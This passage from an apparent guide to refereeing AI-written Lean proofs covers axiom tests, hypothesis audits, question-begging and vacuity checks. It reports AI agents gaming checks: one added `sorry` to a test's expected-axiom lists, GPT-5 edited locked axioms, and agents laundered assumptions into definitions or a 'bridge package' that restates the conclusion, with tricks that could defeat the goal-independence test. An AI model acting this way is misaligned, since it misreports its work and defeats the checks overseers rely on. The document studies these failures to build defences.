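#guard_msgs in
#print axioms main
```

The comment contains the expected output, and `#guard_msgs` raises an error if the actual output differs. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* uses tests like this for all 56 of its declarations. Lu and colleagues' project has 68 assertions that a declaration depends only on standard axioms, and another 228 that a declaration depends on no unfinished proof.

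These tests work only if the prover can't change the expected answer. On May 20, 2026, an important theorem in Lu and colleagues' project depended on a helper lemma that still contained a `sorry`, so the axiom test failed. An agent in an automated repair session then added `sorry` to two of the test's lists of expected axioms. An audit detected the edit fourteen minutes later. The next recorded repair restored both lists and proved the lemma, and the weakened test never reached the project's main branch. Lu and colleagues found no other case of an agent loosening these lists.

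The agent's motive is unclear, and a referee doesn't need to know it. The repair session was supposed to get a failing check to pass, and editing the list of expected axioms was an easy way to do that. Those lists needed the same protection that the project already gave the instructions for its reviewing agents. The review system read the instructions from the protected main branch, so an agent could propose new ones but could not have its own work judged by them.

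Whoever is being audited should not be able to edit any part of the audit. For comparator, this includes the challenge, the configuration file with its permitted axioms, and the files that control the build. Reservoir's *lean eval*, the page for a Lean benchmark, lists the files solvers may edit and the trusted files they should leave alone. An instruction alone is weak protection, as GPT-5 showed by editing supposedly locked axioms. When Lwin's system reviews a solution to a benchmark problem, it copies only the solver's permitted files into a clean workspace, which leaves out any changes to the trusted files.

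The referee must also make sure the checks apply to the file the prover finally delivers. Lwin's system computes a digest, a short code that changes if the file changes, and accepts a proof only if the verifier and the reviewer both approved a file with that digest. *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, uses similar digests to compare the current theorem statements with an approved snapshot. Its audit script also rebuilds the project privately, checks that nobody has altered the audit tool, and reports who last wrote to the audited files.

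## Reviewing each hypothesis against the source and the conclusion

When an agent writes both the statement and the proof, comparator has no independent statement to compare them with. A referee then has to check where each hypothesis came from and whether it already contains the conclusion. The source is usually a textbook or a research paper, so much of the work is careful reading, though programs can do part of it.

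### A row for every assumption

Wei and colleagues used an auditing agent, the Auditor, which kept a table for each main theorem that the project formalized from Aad van der Vaart's textbook *Asymptotic Statistics*. Each table had a row for every hypothesis, every instance constraint (a type-class assumption in square brackets) and every field of a definition that the project wrote itself. Each row gave a quotation from the book, a page reference and one of four classifications.

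| Classification | What justifies the condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence | The book states it, in the theorem or in the proof | The loss function is lower semicontinuous, a weak form of continuity |
| Implied | A sentence in the book presupposes it | A distribution has a finite second moment, because the book mentions its covariance matrix |
| Lean artifact | Lean or Mathlib needs it to express the statement | An estimator is measurable, so that Lean can form its distribution |
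| Potential drift | Nothing in the book | The loss grows without bound as the error grows |

The "Lean artifact" label is the easiest to abuse because an agent can describe almost any convenient assumption as a technicality. The rules therefore require the agent to name the Lean construction that needs the condition, and they forbid "implicit in book" as the only justification. Agents treat a row marked as potential drift as a mistake in the proof strategy and first look for a proof that doesn't need the condition. If a counterexample or repeated failure suggests that the theorem needs it, a person decides whether to accept the condition.

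The audit runs on the first draft of the statement, after any change to a main theorem or an audited definition, and whenever an agent reports that it is stuck because it lacks an assumption. Programs check for `sorry` and unexpected axioms. The Auditor then compares the hypotheses, the conclusion, the instance constraints and the definition fields with the book, and considers whether the assumptions can all be true at once.

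Another program stores a snapshot of each main theorem's full statement and of the project's definitions behind it. It rejects any change to the snapshot that comes without a change to the table. The team chose not to expand every symbol, which would have produced about 100,000 lines, so that the snapshot would be readable at under a thousand. As a result, the snapshot would not reveal a swap between two type-class instances that print identically.

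The finished library has about 80,700 lines, and none of its five main theorems has a potential-drift row. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the workflow treats a theorem as finished only after the agents have removed every such row or a person has approved it. The Auditor also ran on the same model as the agents it audited, Claude Opus 4.7, and Wei and colleagues don't measure how often it accepted an unsupported condition. Better evidence comes from two cases in which the Auditor rejected theorems that had passed every mechanical check.

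The classifications also don't show whether a theorem is as strong as the one in the book, because they record only where each condition came from. For example, van der Vaart states the local asymptotic minimax bound for every "bowl-shaped" loss function and any sequence of estimators, but the proof in the book covers only lower semicontinuous losses and estimators whose scaled errors don't escape to infinity. The Lean theorem includes both restrictions, and the audit rates them high-confidence because the book states them at the start of the proof. That is reasonable for a project that formalizes the published argument, but someone who asked for the theorem as printed would get a narrower one.

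### Assumptions that move into definitions

The minimax bound was also the subject of the first episode. Roughly, it is a lower limit, determined by a certain normal distribution, on the worst-case risk of any estimator. A loss function is bowl-shaped if it is symmetric around zero and if, for every c, the set of errors with loss at most c is convex.

The agents first tried a shortcut that merged two steps of the book's proof. When it ran into obstacles, they gradually added four conditions to the candidate statements: the loss grows without bound, the loss is continuous, a certain average risk is bounded, and the estimated quantity depends measurably on the parameter. The result compiled with no `sorry` and used only the standard axioms.

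A bowl-shaped loss need not satisfy the growth condition, since the loss that is zero everywhere is bowl-shaped but doesn't grow. The bound is trivial for that loss, but the condition also excludes every loss that caps the penalty for large errors, and the book's theorem covers many of those. The Auditor found no basis in the book for any of the four conditions. The agents went back to planning and produced a proof that followed the book more closely and needed none of them.

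The second episode concerned the semi-parametric convolution theorem. It says that the limiting distribution of a well-behaved estimator is that of a normal variable plus independent noise, so the estimator can't be more precise than the normal part. Three unsupported assumptions appeared as the work went on:

- a bounded-density condition on the "tangent set", the collection of directions in which the statistical model can vary;
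- a uniform rate of convergence for a derivative, where the book requires convergence only along each path separately;
- a ready-made family of paths, which the book constructs inside the proof.

The bounded-density and uniform-rate conditions became hypotheses of the main theorem. After the Auditor flagged them, the agents tried moving them from the theorem into the definitions of "tangent set" and "pathwise differentiable" as fields. This removed them from the list of hypotheses, but every theorem that used either definition still assumed the extra condition, and a reader could see this only by opening the definition.

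This is definition drift, and the audit exposed it because the audit has rows for definition fields as well as hypotheses. The book's definitions contain neither condition. The agents reversed the change, which put both conditions back on the list of unsupported hypotheses. They eventually rebuilt the proof around a construction from one of the book's examples, and the new proof needed none of the three assumptions.

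An extra field is sometimes justified. The project has two definitions of a smoothly varying model, and agents gave both a field requiring a certain function to be square-integrable. The field passed the audit in one definition because, as mentioned earlier, Lean gives an integral a value even when the function is not integrable. In the other, the agents removed the field after restating the limit with a norm that is infinite for such functions, which made the field unnecessary. A referee who looked only at the field's name could not tell these cases apart.

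A definition can also contain the entire conclusion. The paper that Lu and colleagues formalized describes an operator as a sum over the edges of a graph and shows that it equals a matrix expression. An early Lean draft defined the operator as that matrix expression. This made the equation true by definition, and its proof was `rfl`, which tells Lean that the two sides are the same. Automated reviewers noticed 29 days later. Reviewing the theorem's hypotheses would not have revealed the fault, because it was in the definition.

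### Conditions that the source leaves out

Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, applied the same four classifications to five classical results in statistics. Of the 35 conditions, 22 appear explicitly in the sources, 9 are implicit there, 3 are Lean artifacts, and 1 is a potential drift. AI tools drafted the classifications and Coretto checked them, so the counts describe only this project.

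The potential drift was a gap in a familiar argument, not an agent's evasion. One step in a common proof that maximum likelihood estimates are approximately normal is that the average of n functions, evaluated at a point between the estimate and the true value, converges "by the law of large numbers". The ordinary law applies to a fixed point, but this point depends on the data and moves as n grows.

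Convergence at every fixed point does not guarantee the same limit along moving points. For example, let fₙ equal 1 at the point 1/n and 0 everywhere else. At any fixed point, fₙ is eventually 0, but fₙ(1/n) is always 1, even though the points 1/n converge to 0. The proof therefore needs a stronger result, which other textbooks supply, and the theorem still holds. So a condition with no basis in the cited source is a reason to investigate, and the source may be wrong.

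Coretto's project also contains a mismatch between a theorem's name and what it proves, which no list of hypotheses would show. The theorem `normal_mle_consistent` proves that two formulas, based on the sample mean and variance, converge to the true values. Nothing in the Lean code proves that these formulas give the maximum likelihood estimate (the "mle" in the name). Coretto says so, and the missing fact is standard, but a reader who trusted the name would think that Lean had checked it.

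### Which assumptions the proof uses

In *KAPPA*, a reviewing agent compares the draft statement with the source paper before any proving starts. The digests mentioned earlier, which *KAPPA* calls fingerprints, then add evidence that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. They cover each theorem's full statement and the body of each definition, so they expose any hypothesis added later.

After the proof is finished, another program traces which hypotheses the proof uses. In one test paper, a corollary's proof cites a lemma that the paper did not properly prove. The draft therefore listed the lemma as an assumption of the corollary. The trace showed that the Lean proof never used the lemma, so *KAPPA* could classify the corollary as proved without conditions.

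When the same language model checked the papers with Lean but without this procedure, it reported some statements as proved although it had proved only narrower ones. None of *KAPPA*'s verdicts went beyond its Lean evidence, though the comparison covers only a handful of papers.

An unused hypothesis can also be a symptom of something worse. The main theorem in Lu and colleagues' project says that if two provers pass a certain test with high probability, then measurements with particular properties exist. A draft from April 12, 2026 had three hypotheses: the provers pass the test, a sampling parameter is large enough, and a "bridge package" is available. The package was a structure whose one field asserted that the required measurements exist. The proof was a single line:

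```
exact hbridge.witness
```

The proof extracts the conclusion from a hypothesis that already contains it. It uses neither of the other hypotheses, but a theorem about passing a test should require the assumption that someone passed it.

A search that only looks for a hypothesis's name can easily miss an unused one, even when nobody meant to hide it. An early proof of another theorem in the project contained the line `let _ := hcons`, which mentions the hypothesis `hcons` but does nothing with it. Such a search would have counted `hcons` as used.

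Lu and colleagues wrote two programs to look for such shortcuts. One compares the terms in each hypothesis with those in the conclusion. When they ran it on 23 dated versions of the project, it found a match in only one, where a hypothesis shared all 11 of the conclusion's significant terms. It is a reasonable check for blatant copying, but an agent can hide the copy inside a structure.

The other program searches the theorems that represent results from the paper for telltale words such as "Bridge", "Package" and "Assumptions". Matches peaked at 63 declarations on May 6 and fell to zero by the end of May 11, the day the check became compulsory. Renaming the declarations would have produced the same drop, so the zero means little without the mathematical reviews that accompanied it.

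### When does a hypothesis beg the question?

The bridge package is an easy case because the hypothesis is the conclusion. Less obvious cases need a stricter test of begging the question than whether a premise, together with the others, guarantees the conclusion, because every premise of a valid argument does that. John Stuart Mill complained in *A System of Logic* (1843) that the syllogism begs the question for this reason. Anyone who asserts that all men are mortal has already asserted it of Socrates, so the argument that Socrates is a man and therefore mortal seems to assume what it is meant to prove.

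In *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, Rushby (2020) lets Q be the suspect premise, P the other premises and C the conclusion. The most blatant Q would be "P implies C" itself, but a rule that condemned every Q from which "P implies C" follows would condemn every premise of every proof. This is because P and Q together prove C, so by the deduction theorem Q always proves "P implies C".

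Rushby looked for a narrower definition with the help of the proof assistant PVS, using Anselm's eleventh-century argument for the existence of God as the test case. A simple formal version has two premises:

1. There is something than which nothing is greater.
2. If a thing does not exist in reality, then something is greater than it.

The thing in premise 1 must therefore exist in reality, since otherwise, by premise 2, something would be greater than it. Premise 2 is equivalent to saying that if nothing is greater than a thing, then that thing exists in reality. Stated this way, it gives the conclusion from premise 1 in one step, which makes the argument look much less impressive.

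Rushby proposes three definitions:

- *Strict begging*: given P, the premise Q and the conclusion C are equivalent. Since P and Q already prove C, the extra requirement is that P and C prove Q.
- *Weak begging*: Q and C become equivalent after someone adds a further premise that seems harmless in context.
- *Indirect begging*: after routine steps, the proof has one important goal left, and Q supplies exactly that goal.

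Premise 2 strictly begs the question in a version by Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta, which also assumes that of any two different beings, one is greater. If the conclusion is true, the greatest being g exists in reality, so any being x that doesn't exist in reality is different from g. One of the two must then be greater, and nothing is greater than g, so g is greater than x. Every being that doesn't exist in reality therefore has something greater than it, which is premise 2.

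This derivation fails if some beings can't be compared, because x and g might be one such pair. Premise 2 then begs the question only weakly, and someone has to judge whether assuming that all beings are comparable is harmless.

Indirect begging is the most useful idea for detecting hypothesis laundering. In another version of Anselm's argument, Rushby carried out the routine steps in PVS until one goal remained: given a being a that exists in reality and a being b that doesn't, show that a is greater than b. Replacing a and b with arbitrary beings gives exactly the premise added in that version. Rushby says the premise looks reverse-engineered. An agent launders a hypothesis in the same way when it gets stuck on a goal and assumes it. A referee can check for this in Lean by removing the hypothesis, running the proof until it fails, and comparing the unproved goal with the hypothesis.

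### The strict test on n² + n + 41

The strict test is whether the conclusion, together with the other premises, implies the suspect hypothesis. In Variant B it does, because the hypothesis is that m² + m + 41 is prime for every m and the conclusion is that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n. The test works only if the conclusion covers every n, since the single case n = 0, that 41 is prime, doesn't imply the hypothesis.

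Variant C's hypothesis that n is less than 40 narrows the theorem but does not beg the question. If it did, n would have to be less than 40 whenever n² + n + 41 is prime, but n = 42 gives 1847, which is prime. Variant A's hypothesis n > 2 does not beg the question either, since n = 1 satisfies the other hypothesis, n² < 2n, and gives a prime, but is not greater than 2. Variant A's fault is instead that its hypotheses contradict each other.

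The strict test also rejects good hypotheses. For example, every prime p greater than 2 is odd. If p is prime and odd, then p is not 2, so p is greater than 2. The conclusion therefore implies the hypothesis, and the test rejects `2 < p` as begging the question. But the theorem needs this hypothesis to exclude 2, the only prime for which the conclusion fails. The weakest possible hypothesis will often fail the test because it excludes only the cases where the conclusion is false.

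Rushby found a similar false alarm. In one version of Anselm's argument, the conclusion that some greatest thing exists in reality implies premise 1, that there is some greatest thing. Rushby thinks it would be unreasonable to object to premise 1, which supplies the thing the conclusion is about. He says the definitions identify candidates, which a person then has to judge.

Another problem arises when P includes a library as large as Mathlib. Given the library, any two statements provable from it are equivalent, and so are any two disprovable from it. The hypothesis "there are infinitely many primes" would then strictly beg the question in any theorem provable from Mathlib without it, even though the hypothesis is only redundant and is unrelated to the conclusion.

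Both problems are reasons to check how much work it takes to get from the hypothesis to the conclusion. Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter, who wrote the version of Anselm's argument with the reverse-engineered premise, reject the charge of question-begging. They point out that a valid argument must contain its conclusion in its premises, and that it can still be persuasive if the conclusion is well hidden. Rushby accepts this but considers the conclusion poorly hidden if one can expose it just by rearranging "and", "or" and "not" or by unfolding definitions.

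By that standard, Variant B still fails. So does the version that assumes no value has a divisor strictly between 1 and itself, because that assumption only unfolds the definition of "prime". The theorem about odd primes narrowly passes, because its proof has to apply the definition of "prime" to the divisor 2.

Rushby also has a test that doesn't involve the converse. In the simple version of Anselm's argument, one can restate premise 2 as "whatever is God exists in reality" and complete the proof without using the definition of God. The same proof would then establish that a perfect island exists, as the monk Gaunilo objected in Anselm's time.

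The equivalent for Lean is to replace "prime" with an arbitrary property everywhere in the theorem, including the hypotheses. Variant B's proof still works, so it contains no mathematics about primes, while Variant C's fails because it relies on checking forty specific numbers. Rushby calls an argument "vacuous" if it still works after the replacement, which is different from having hypotheses that can never hold.

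### Practical tests for a single hypothesis

Deleting a hypothesis and trying to prove or refute what remains is the most informative thing a referee can do. There are three possible results:

- The proof still works. The hypothesis was unnecessary, and the author should remove it.
- Someone finds a counterexample. The theorem needs some condition, though perhaps a weaker one.
- Nobody finds a proof or a counterexample. The hypothesis may be a step that the agent was unable to prove, and the referee should ask for its source.

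Deleting the hypothesis from Variant B or Variant C exposes the counterexample n = 40, so this test doesn't distinguish them. A referee can tell them apart by checking whether the conclusion implies the hypothesis. If the referee deletes n > 2 from Variant A, the remaining condition n² < 2n holds only for n = 1. The value there, 43, is prime, so the shortened theorem is true, but it covers only that case.

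It also helps to look for ordinary cases in which the hypothesis fails. At one stage the proof in Lu and colleagues' project assumed that the matrix Z solving a certain optimization problem is always at least as large as the identity matrix. This fails in about the simplest case, one dimension, where matrices are just numbers. If the problem is to maximize t/2 for t between 0 and 1, its companion problem, which defines Z, is to find the smallest number that is at least 1/2. So Z = 1/2, which is less than 1. The agents later found a proof that doesn't need the assumption.

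*KAPPA* found the same kind of fault in a published paper on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples. The paper calls a corollary "a direct consequence" of a theorem, but the theorem requires a bound on how fast a gradient grows. *KAPPA* proved in Lean that the bound fails for members of the corollary's family with a parameter β between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.58). The authors' correction, published seven years after the paper and unavailable to the agents, gives the same range.

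Finally, a referee can compare the length of the proof with the known difficulty of the claim. The one-line proof of Lu and colleagues' main theorem replaced an argument that takes about a hundred pages on paper. A gap that large is a very strong warning, but most cases are less clear. A short Lean proof may rely on a long one already in Mathlib, and the short proof of Erdős Problem 124 was a genuine proof of an easier problem.

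A long proof is weak evidence that the hypotheses are acceptable. The main theorem in Ilin's plasma project had 42 hypotheses at one point, even though there was plenty of real mathematics behind it. Checking proof length works well for finding hypotheses that contain the whole conclusion, but it often misses those that remove one difficult step or narrow the claim.

### Honest conditional theorems

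Mathematicians often prove results that depend on something unproved, which is fine if they say so. *KAPPA* has a separate verdict for these theorems, "verified conditionally". If a paper cites a lemma or uses a fact without proof, the agents write it as a named hypothesis, never as an axiom. Each hypothesis also has a label showing, for example, whether the paper cites it, asserts it without proof, or uses it without stating it. These labeled hypotheses give the reader a list of exactly what remains to be checked.

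Coretto assumes the central limit theorem in this way because the project's version of Mathlib didn't include it. By October 2026 Mathlib had a proof, so someone could now discharge the hypothesis. Chen and Huang make one of their theorems about chemical computation conditional on three named inputs. They also build a simplifying assumption about large populations into their definition of "computes", which would look like definition drift if they hadn't disclosed it.

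People sometimes omit such disclosures too. Chen and Huang found that a published construction depended on Catalan's conjecture, which says that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive perfect powers. Preda Mihăilescu proved the conjecture in 2002, but readers would not have known that the construction needed such a deep result.

Hypotheses assumed in good faith can turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is roughly the claim that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had long argued that other problems are hard by proving theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then problem X has no fast algorithm". In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a proof checked in Lean. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted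 simpler proofs within days.

All those theorems are still true, but they are now implications from a false premise, which hold whatever the conclusion is, so they no longer give any reason to think that X is hard. A reviewer checking the hypothesis could not have discovered this in advance without solving a famous open problem.

These theorems still differ from laundered ones in ways that a referee can check. The hypothesis is named in the statement, and only the implication is claimed. The hypothesis was a public conjecture about a different problem, not a step that the author could not prove. The proofs also typically contain a method for translating a 3-SAT puzzle into an instance of problem X without making it much larger, and that method works without the hypothesis. Removing the hypothesis from Variant B, or from the theorem with the bridge package, leaves no result.

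Labeling a result "conditional" doesn't justify assuming a hypothesis that someone has already refuted. One of *KAPPA*'s test papers claims that the sample variance s² is never more than the average of the squared observations. This is false for the two observations 1 and −1, where s² is 2 and the average is 1. A corollary uses the claim to show that s² is at most 2 when every observation is between −1 and 1. The corollary is true, but its proof is invalid.

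*KAPPA* at first classified the corollary as verified, conditional on the claim, as its designers had expected. But the observations 1 and −1 also satisfy the corollary's own conditions, so the claim was false even in the restricted form the corollary needed. An agent noticed an unresolved point while preparing the report, and the final verdict was that the paper's argument had a gap.

Naming a hypothesis also makes it easier to find the theorems that depend on it if it is later refuted. If a project defines the Exponential Time Hypothesis once and uses that definition in every theorem that assumes it, a text search will find them all. If agents have instead scattered unnamed versions of the assumption through the project's structures and definitions, someone has to reread the project to find the affected theorems.

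## Testing whether the hypotheses contradict each other

A reviewer who checks hypotheses one at a time can approve each of them and miss that they contradict each other. Two mechanical tests can detect this. In the *search for `False`*, a referee keeps the theorem's hypotheses, replaces its conclusion with `False`, and has automated provers try to prove the new statement. This search doesn't need a proof of the theorem, so it can run before anyone has attempted one. In the *goal-independence test*, the referee takes a finished proof, replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary proposition Q, and checks whether the proof still compiles. This takes only one extra compilation.

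If the hypotheses imply `False`, they can't all hold. A proof that they imply every proposition Q shows the same thing, because Q can be `False`. Either proof must contain no `sorry` and use only trusted axioms. The referee learns much less when a test finds no contradiction.

### Running both tests on n² + n + 41

For Variant A, the two tests look like this:

```
-- search for False
example (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 2 < n) (h₂ : n^2 < 2*n) : False := by
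  nlinarith

-- goal-independence test
example (Q : Prop) (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 2 < n) (h₂ : n^2 < 2*n) : Q := by
  exfalso; nlinarith
```

Lean accepts both proofs, so Variant A fails both tests. The second proof is the submitted proof, unchanged. It works for any Q because `exfalso` immediately discards the conclusion.

Variant B's whole proof is `h n`, which proves that n² + n + 41 is prime. That is no use if the conclusion is Q, so the altered version doesn't compile and Variant B passes the goal-independence test. The search for `False` catches it by trying m = 40:

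```
example (h : ∀ m : ℕ, Nat.Prime (m^2 + m + 41)) : False :=
  absurd (h 40) (by norm_num)
```

Here `h 40` is a proof that 1681 is prime, `norm_num` proves that it isn't, and `absurd` combines the two. The prover has to find the number 40, which it can do by trying small values in turn. If the first failure were at a thirty-digit number, this search would not reach it in practice.

Variant C is narrow but not vacuous, so it should pass both tests, and it does. Its proof checks that forty specific numbers are prime, which doesn't help to prove Q, and no prover can derive `False` from the hypothesis n < 40, because n = 0 satisfies it.

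Either test can miss a contradiction if the referee replaces too much of the theorem with `False`. Lean lets an author write hypotheses after the colon, as in `theorem T : ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → n^2 < 2*n → ...`. Replacing everything after the colon would delete the contradictory hypotheses, and the search would find nothing. The referee therefore has to move all the variables and hypotheses to the left of the colon first. The variables matter because a type can be empty. `Fin k` is Lean's type of natural numbers below k, so "let x be a member of `Fin 0`" is contradictory on its own. Ammanamanchi and colleagues have a separate checker for empty types.

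### Filtering training data

*DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the search for `False` to clean training data and called this "hypothesis rejection". The data came from 869,659 competition problems in English, which a language model translated into Lean. Some of the translations were provable only because their hypotheses were inconsistent. One assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1, and concluded that a certain angle equals 5π/3. The model derived `False` by setting z = 1.

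Another translation assumed that a single number D equals the determinant of this matrix for all nonzero a, b and c, and concluded that D² = 154:

```
a  b  c
1  4  9
3  1  2
```

The determinant is −a + 25b − 11c. It is 13 when a, b and c are all 1, but 12 when a is 2 and the others are 1, so no such D exists. Xin and colleagues propose a corrected version in which D is the determinant for the given a, b and c. That removes the contradiction, so the statement passes the search for `False`, but the new theorem is still false, since 13² is 169.

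After hypothesis rejection and a quality score that removed overly simple statements, 712,073 statements remained, about 18% fewer than the number of problems. Xin and colleagues don't report how many statements hypothesis rejection alone removed.

At least 20% of the remaining statements were incorrect, and a prover could waste a lot of time on them. Xin and colleagues therefore ran two searches at once for each statement, one for a proof of the conclusion from the hypotheses and one for a proof of its negation from the same hypotheses. Both searches stopped as soon as either succeeded, and the successful proofs of both kinds became training data. According to the paper, a proof of one shows that the other is unprovable, but this is true only if the hypotheses are consistent. If they contradict each other, both searches can succeed, and whichever finishes first adds a vacuous proof to the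 training data. The method therefore relies on hypothesis rejection to remove such statements beforehand.

*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used a different filter to build its benchmark. It negated each whole statement and asked provers such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 to prove the negation. Earlier filters had already discarded about two-thirds of the candidate statements. This one removed another 1.6% of the original total, or roughly one in twenty of the statements that reached it.

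Disproving a whole statement is different from deriving `False` from its hypotheses. To disprove "for every n, if the hypotheses hold then the conclusion holds", a prover needs an n for which the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. A vacuous theorem has no such n, so it cannot be disproved. The table shows what a perfect prover could do with the original claim, that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n, and with the three variants.

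| What the prover tries to show | Original claim | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hypotheses imply `False` | Impossible | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| The hypotheses imply the negated conclusion, for every n | Impossible | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| The whole statement is false | Possible (n = 40) | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The filter in the last row would reject the original claim, which is false but not vacuous, and keep both vacuous versions, so the 1.6% doesn't measure how many candidates were vacuous. The parallel search in the middle row would fail in both directions on the original claim and run until it exhausted its attempts, because the claim is false and proving its negated conclusion would mean proving that n² + n + 41 is never prime, which is false at n = 0.

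Later pipelines use negation more heavily. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang et al., 2025) turns a prover's failures into new training problems. When the prover fails on a hard theorem, the pipeline extracts the steps left unproved and uses them as easier exercises. Some of these steps may be false, so it also adds the negation of each one. A language model screens problems invented by another model, discards those it considers trivial or false, and the negations of the false ones go into the training set. There was good reason to worry about false statements, because when people examined a sample of the unsolved problems in existing Lean datasets, over 80% had formalization errors. Adding negations protects a prover against false statements but does not protect it against vacuous ones.

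Chen and Huang apply the same idea to agents. An agent starts work on an unproved goal only after a separate attempt to disprove it that concentrates on degenerate and boundary cases. Otherwise, the agent could spend unlimited effort on a false goal. They found that checking with a second, independent model was the most reliable method.

### The Fresnel zeros

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a contradiction that every language-model judge they tried had missed. They were using AI agents to formalize the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, NIST's standard online handbook. One entry covers the Fresnel integral C(z), the integral of cos(πt²/2) from 0 to z. The handbook states that C has infinitely many zeros z₁, z₂, … with positive real and imaginary parts. The handbook orders these zeros by increasing absolute value and gives approximate formulas for the real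 and imaginary parts of zₙ when n is large.

The Lean version had four hypotheses about a sequence z:

- `hzero`: C is zero at every term.
- `hquad`: every term is in the first quadrant.
- `hmono`: the real parts strictly increase.
- `hall`: every zero of C in the first quadrant appears in the sequence.

The mistake is in `hmono`, which orders the zeros by real part instead of absolute value. This looks harmless. By the handbook's formulas, the real part of zₙ is close to √(4n − 1) and the imaginary part shrinks towards 0, so the real part and the absolute value are almost equal far along the list. But the four hypotheses can't all hold:

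1. C has a mirror symmetry. If x + iy is a zero, then so is y + ix.
2. The handbook's zeros have imaginary parts that shrink towards 0. Their mirror images are therefore zeros whose real parts shrink towards 0, and these are in the first quadrant too.
3. By `hall`, the mirror images all appear in the sequence.
4. By `hquad` and `hmono`, the first term has a positive real part, which is the smallest in the sequence. But some mirror image has a smaller one.

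The theorem's proof compiled without errors. GPT-5.5 compared the Lean statement with the handbook and called it faithful. In a second check, Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the Lean into English without seeing the comments, and GPT-5.5 approved the translation. Claude Opus 4.6 and two systems designed to score formalizations also accepted the statement. Mei and Douglas ran the goal-independence test, replacing the conclusion with `VacQ`, an opaque proposition (one that Lean can't unfold into anything a tactic could prove). The proof still compiled, so the hypotheses contradict each other.

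Mei and Douglas say the judges failed because the mistake was subtle. A judge that compared the two statements phrase by phrase could have found the changed ordering, but would have needed some complex analysis to see that it mattered. The two orderings nearly agree for the zeros that the handbook's formulas describe, and the contradiction depends on a symmetry that isn't stated in any of the four hypotheses.

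The judges did much better on planted contradictions. GPT-5.5 flagged all 20 statements with impossible hypotheses, and Opus 4.6 flagged 19. The vacuity check, which includes the goal-independence test, flagged none of them, presumably because the altered statements had no finished proofs to test. The Fresnel case is also weaker evidence for the test than it first appears, because someone reviewing the proof had already found the contradiction, and Mei and Douglas added the vacuity check in response. One example can't show how often the test catches contradictions that judges miss.

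### What the tests miss

The search for `False` finds only contradictions that the prover running it can derive. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' vacuity checker uses two of Lean's standard routines, `omega` and `simp`, which easily find the contradiction between x < 0 and x > 0. But `omega` handles only linear arithmetic, so it would miss Variant A, where the contradiction comes from multiplying n by n. The stronger routine `nlinarith` finds the contradiction in Variant A but cannot find the one involving the Fresnel zeros.

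Provers have improved since Xin and colleagues introduced hypothesis rejection. Their model solved 46% of miniF2F's test problems with 64 attempts at each. Fifteen months later, Lin and colleagues' larger model solved 88% with 32 attempts at each, so the search is worth repeating on old datasets with a newer prover. Even so, a hypothesis can be false for reasons that nobody has discovered. Nobody knew why the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false until October 2026.

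The search can also fail because only a trivial case satisfies the hypotheses. In the benchmark problem about an increasing list that ends where it began, a list of one number satisfies both conditions, so no prover can derive `False` from them. The theorem still covers none of the lists the problem is about. A referee can detect this by adding a hypothesis that excludes the trivial case and repeating the search. In this example, the added hypothesis is that the list has at least two numbers.

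The goal-independence test has a different weakness, which is that the result depends on how the author wrote the proof. A proof can exploit a contradiction without ever deriving `False`. Take Pechersky's lemma, which assumes that 1 = 2 and concludes that 3 = 4. Adding 2 to both sides of the hypothesis gives the conclusion. This proof would not work for an arbitrary Q, so the lemma would pass the test. Other proofs use the contradiction only for an intermediate step:

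```
theorem variant_A' (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 2 < n) (h₂ : n^2 < 2*n) :
    Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
  have h : n^2 + n = 0 := by exfalso; nlinarith
  rw [h]; norm_num
```

This proof uses Variant A's contradictory hypotheses to show that n² + n = 0, so it then only has to check that 41 is prime. If Q replaces the conclusion, the `rw` step has nothing to rewrite, so the proof fails to compile.

An even smaller change can defeat the goal-independence test. The line `show Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)` only restates the conclusion, but adding it at the top of Variant A's original proof would stop the altered version from compiling. A prover trained against the test could easily learn to add such a line. None of these tricks affects the search for `False`, which ignores the submitted proof. The goal-independence test is still worth running, because a submitted proof may contain a contradiction that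 the referee's own provers would never have found.

### False alarms

Some lemmas have contradictory hypotheses on purpose. The usual proof that √2 is irrational assumes that p² = 2q² for whole numbers p and q with no common factor, and first shows that p must be even. No such p and q exist, so this lemma is vacuous, and a good prover will derive `False` from its hypotheses. The lemma is still a legitimate step in a proof by contradiction.

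A provable theorem whose stated conclusion is `False` will also fail this test, because replacing its conclusion with `False` changes nothing. The same can happen to a theorem that says "not P", which Lean defines as "P implies `False`". A program that moves hypotheses to the left of the colon must stop before it unfolds the "not", or it will treat P as a hypothesis and report a contradiction in every correct theorem of this form. So a referee should pay most attention to the result for the final theorem, and if a lemma fails, check whether it belongs to a proof by contradiction.

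This also means hypothesis rejection can discard good training data. Lin and colleagues extract unproved steps along with their preconditions. If a step comes from inside a proof by contradiction, its preconditions should be inconsistent, and proving it may still be a useful exercise.

Mei and Douglas's vacuity check produces another kind of false alarm because it also flags theorems that `rfl` or `simp` can prove immediately. Many correct theorems are this easy to prove, such as equations that restate a function's definition. When they ran the check on three outside datasets, it flagged 26 statements that the datasets present as correct, and expert reviewers dismissed 21 of these alarms. We can learn little about the goal-independence test itself from these figures, since two of the three datasets contain no proofs for it to use. Mei and Douglas deliberately made their checks strict because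 they would rather flag a correct statement than miss an incorrect one, and they hope to reduce the false alarms in later versions.

### Shrinking a contradiction to its core

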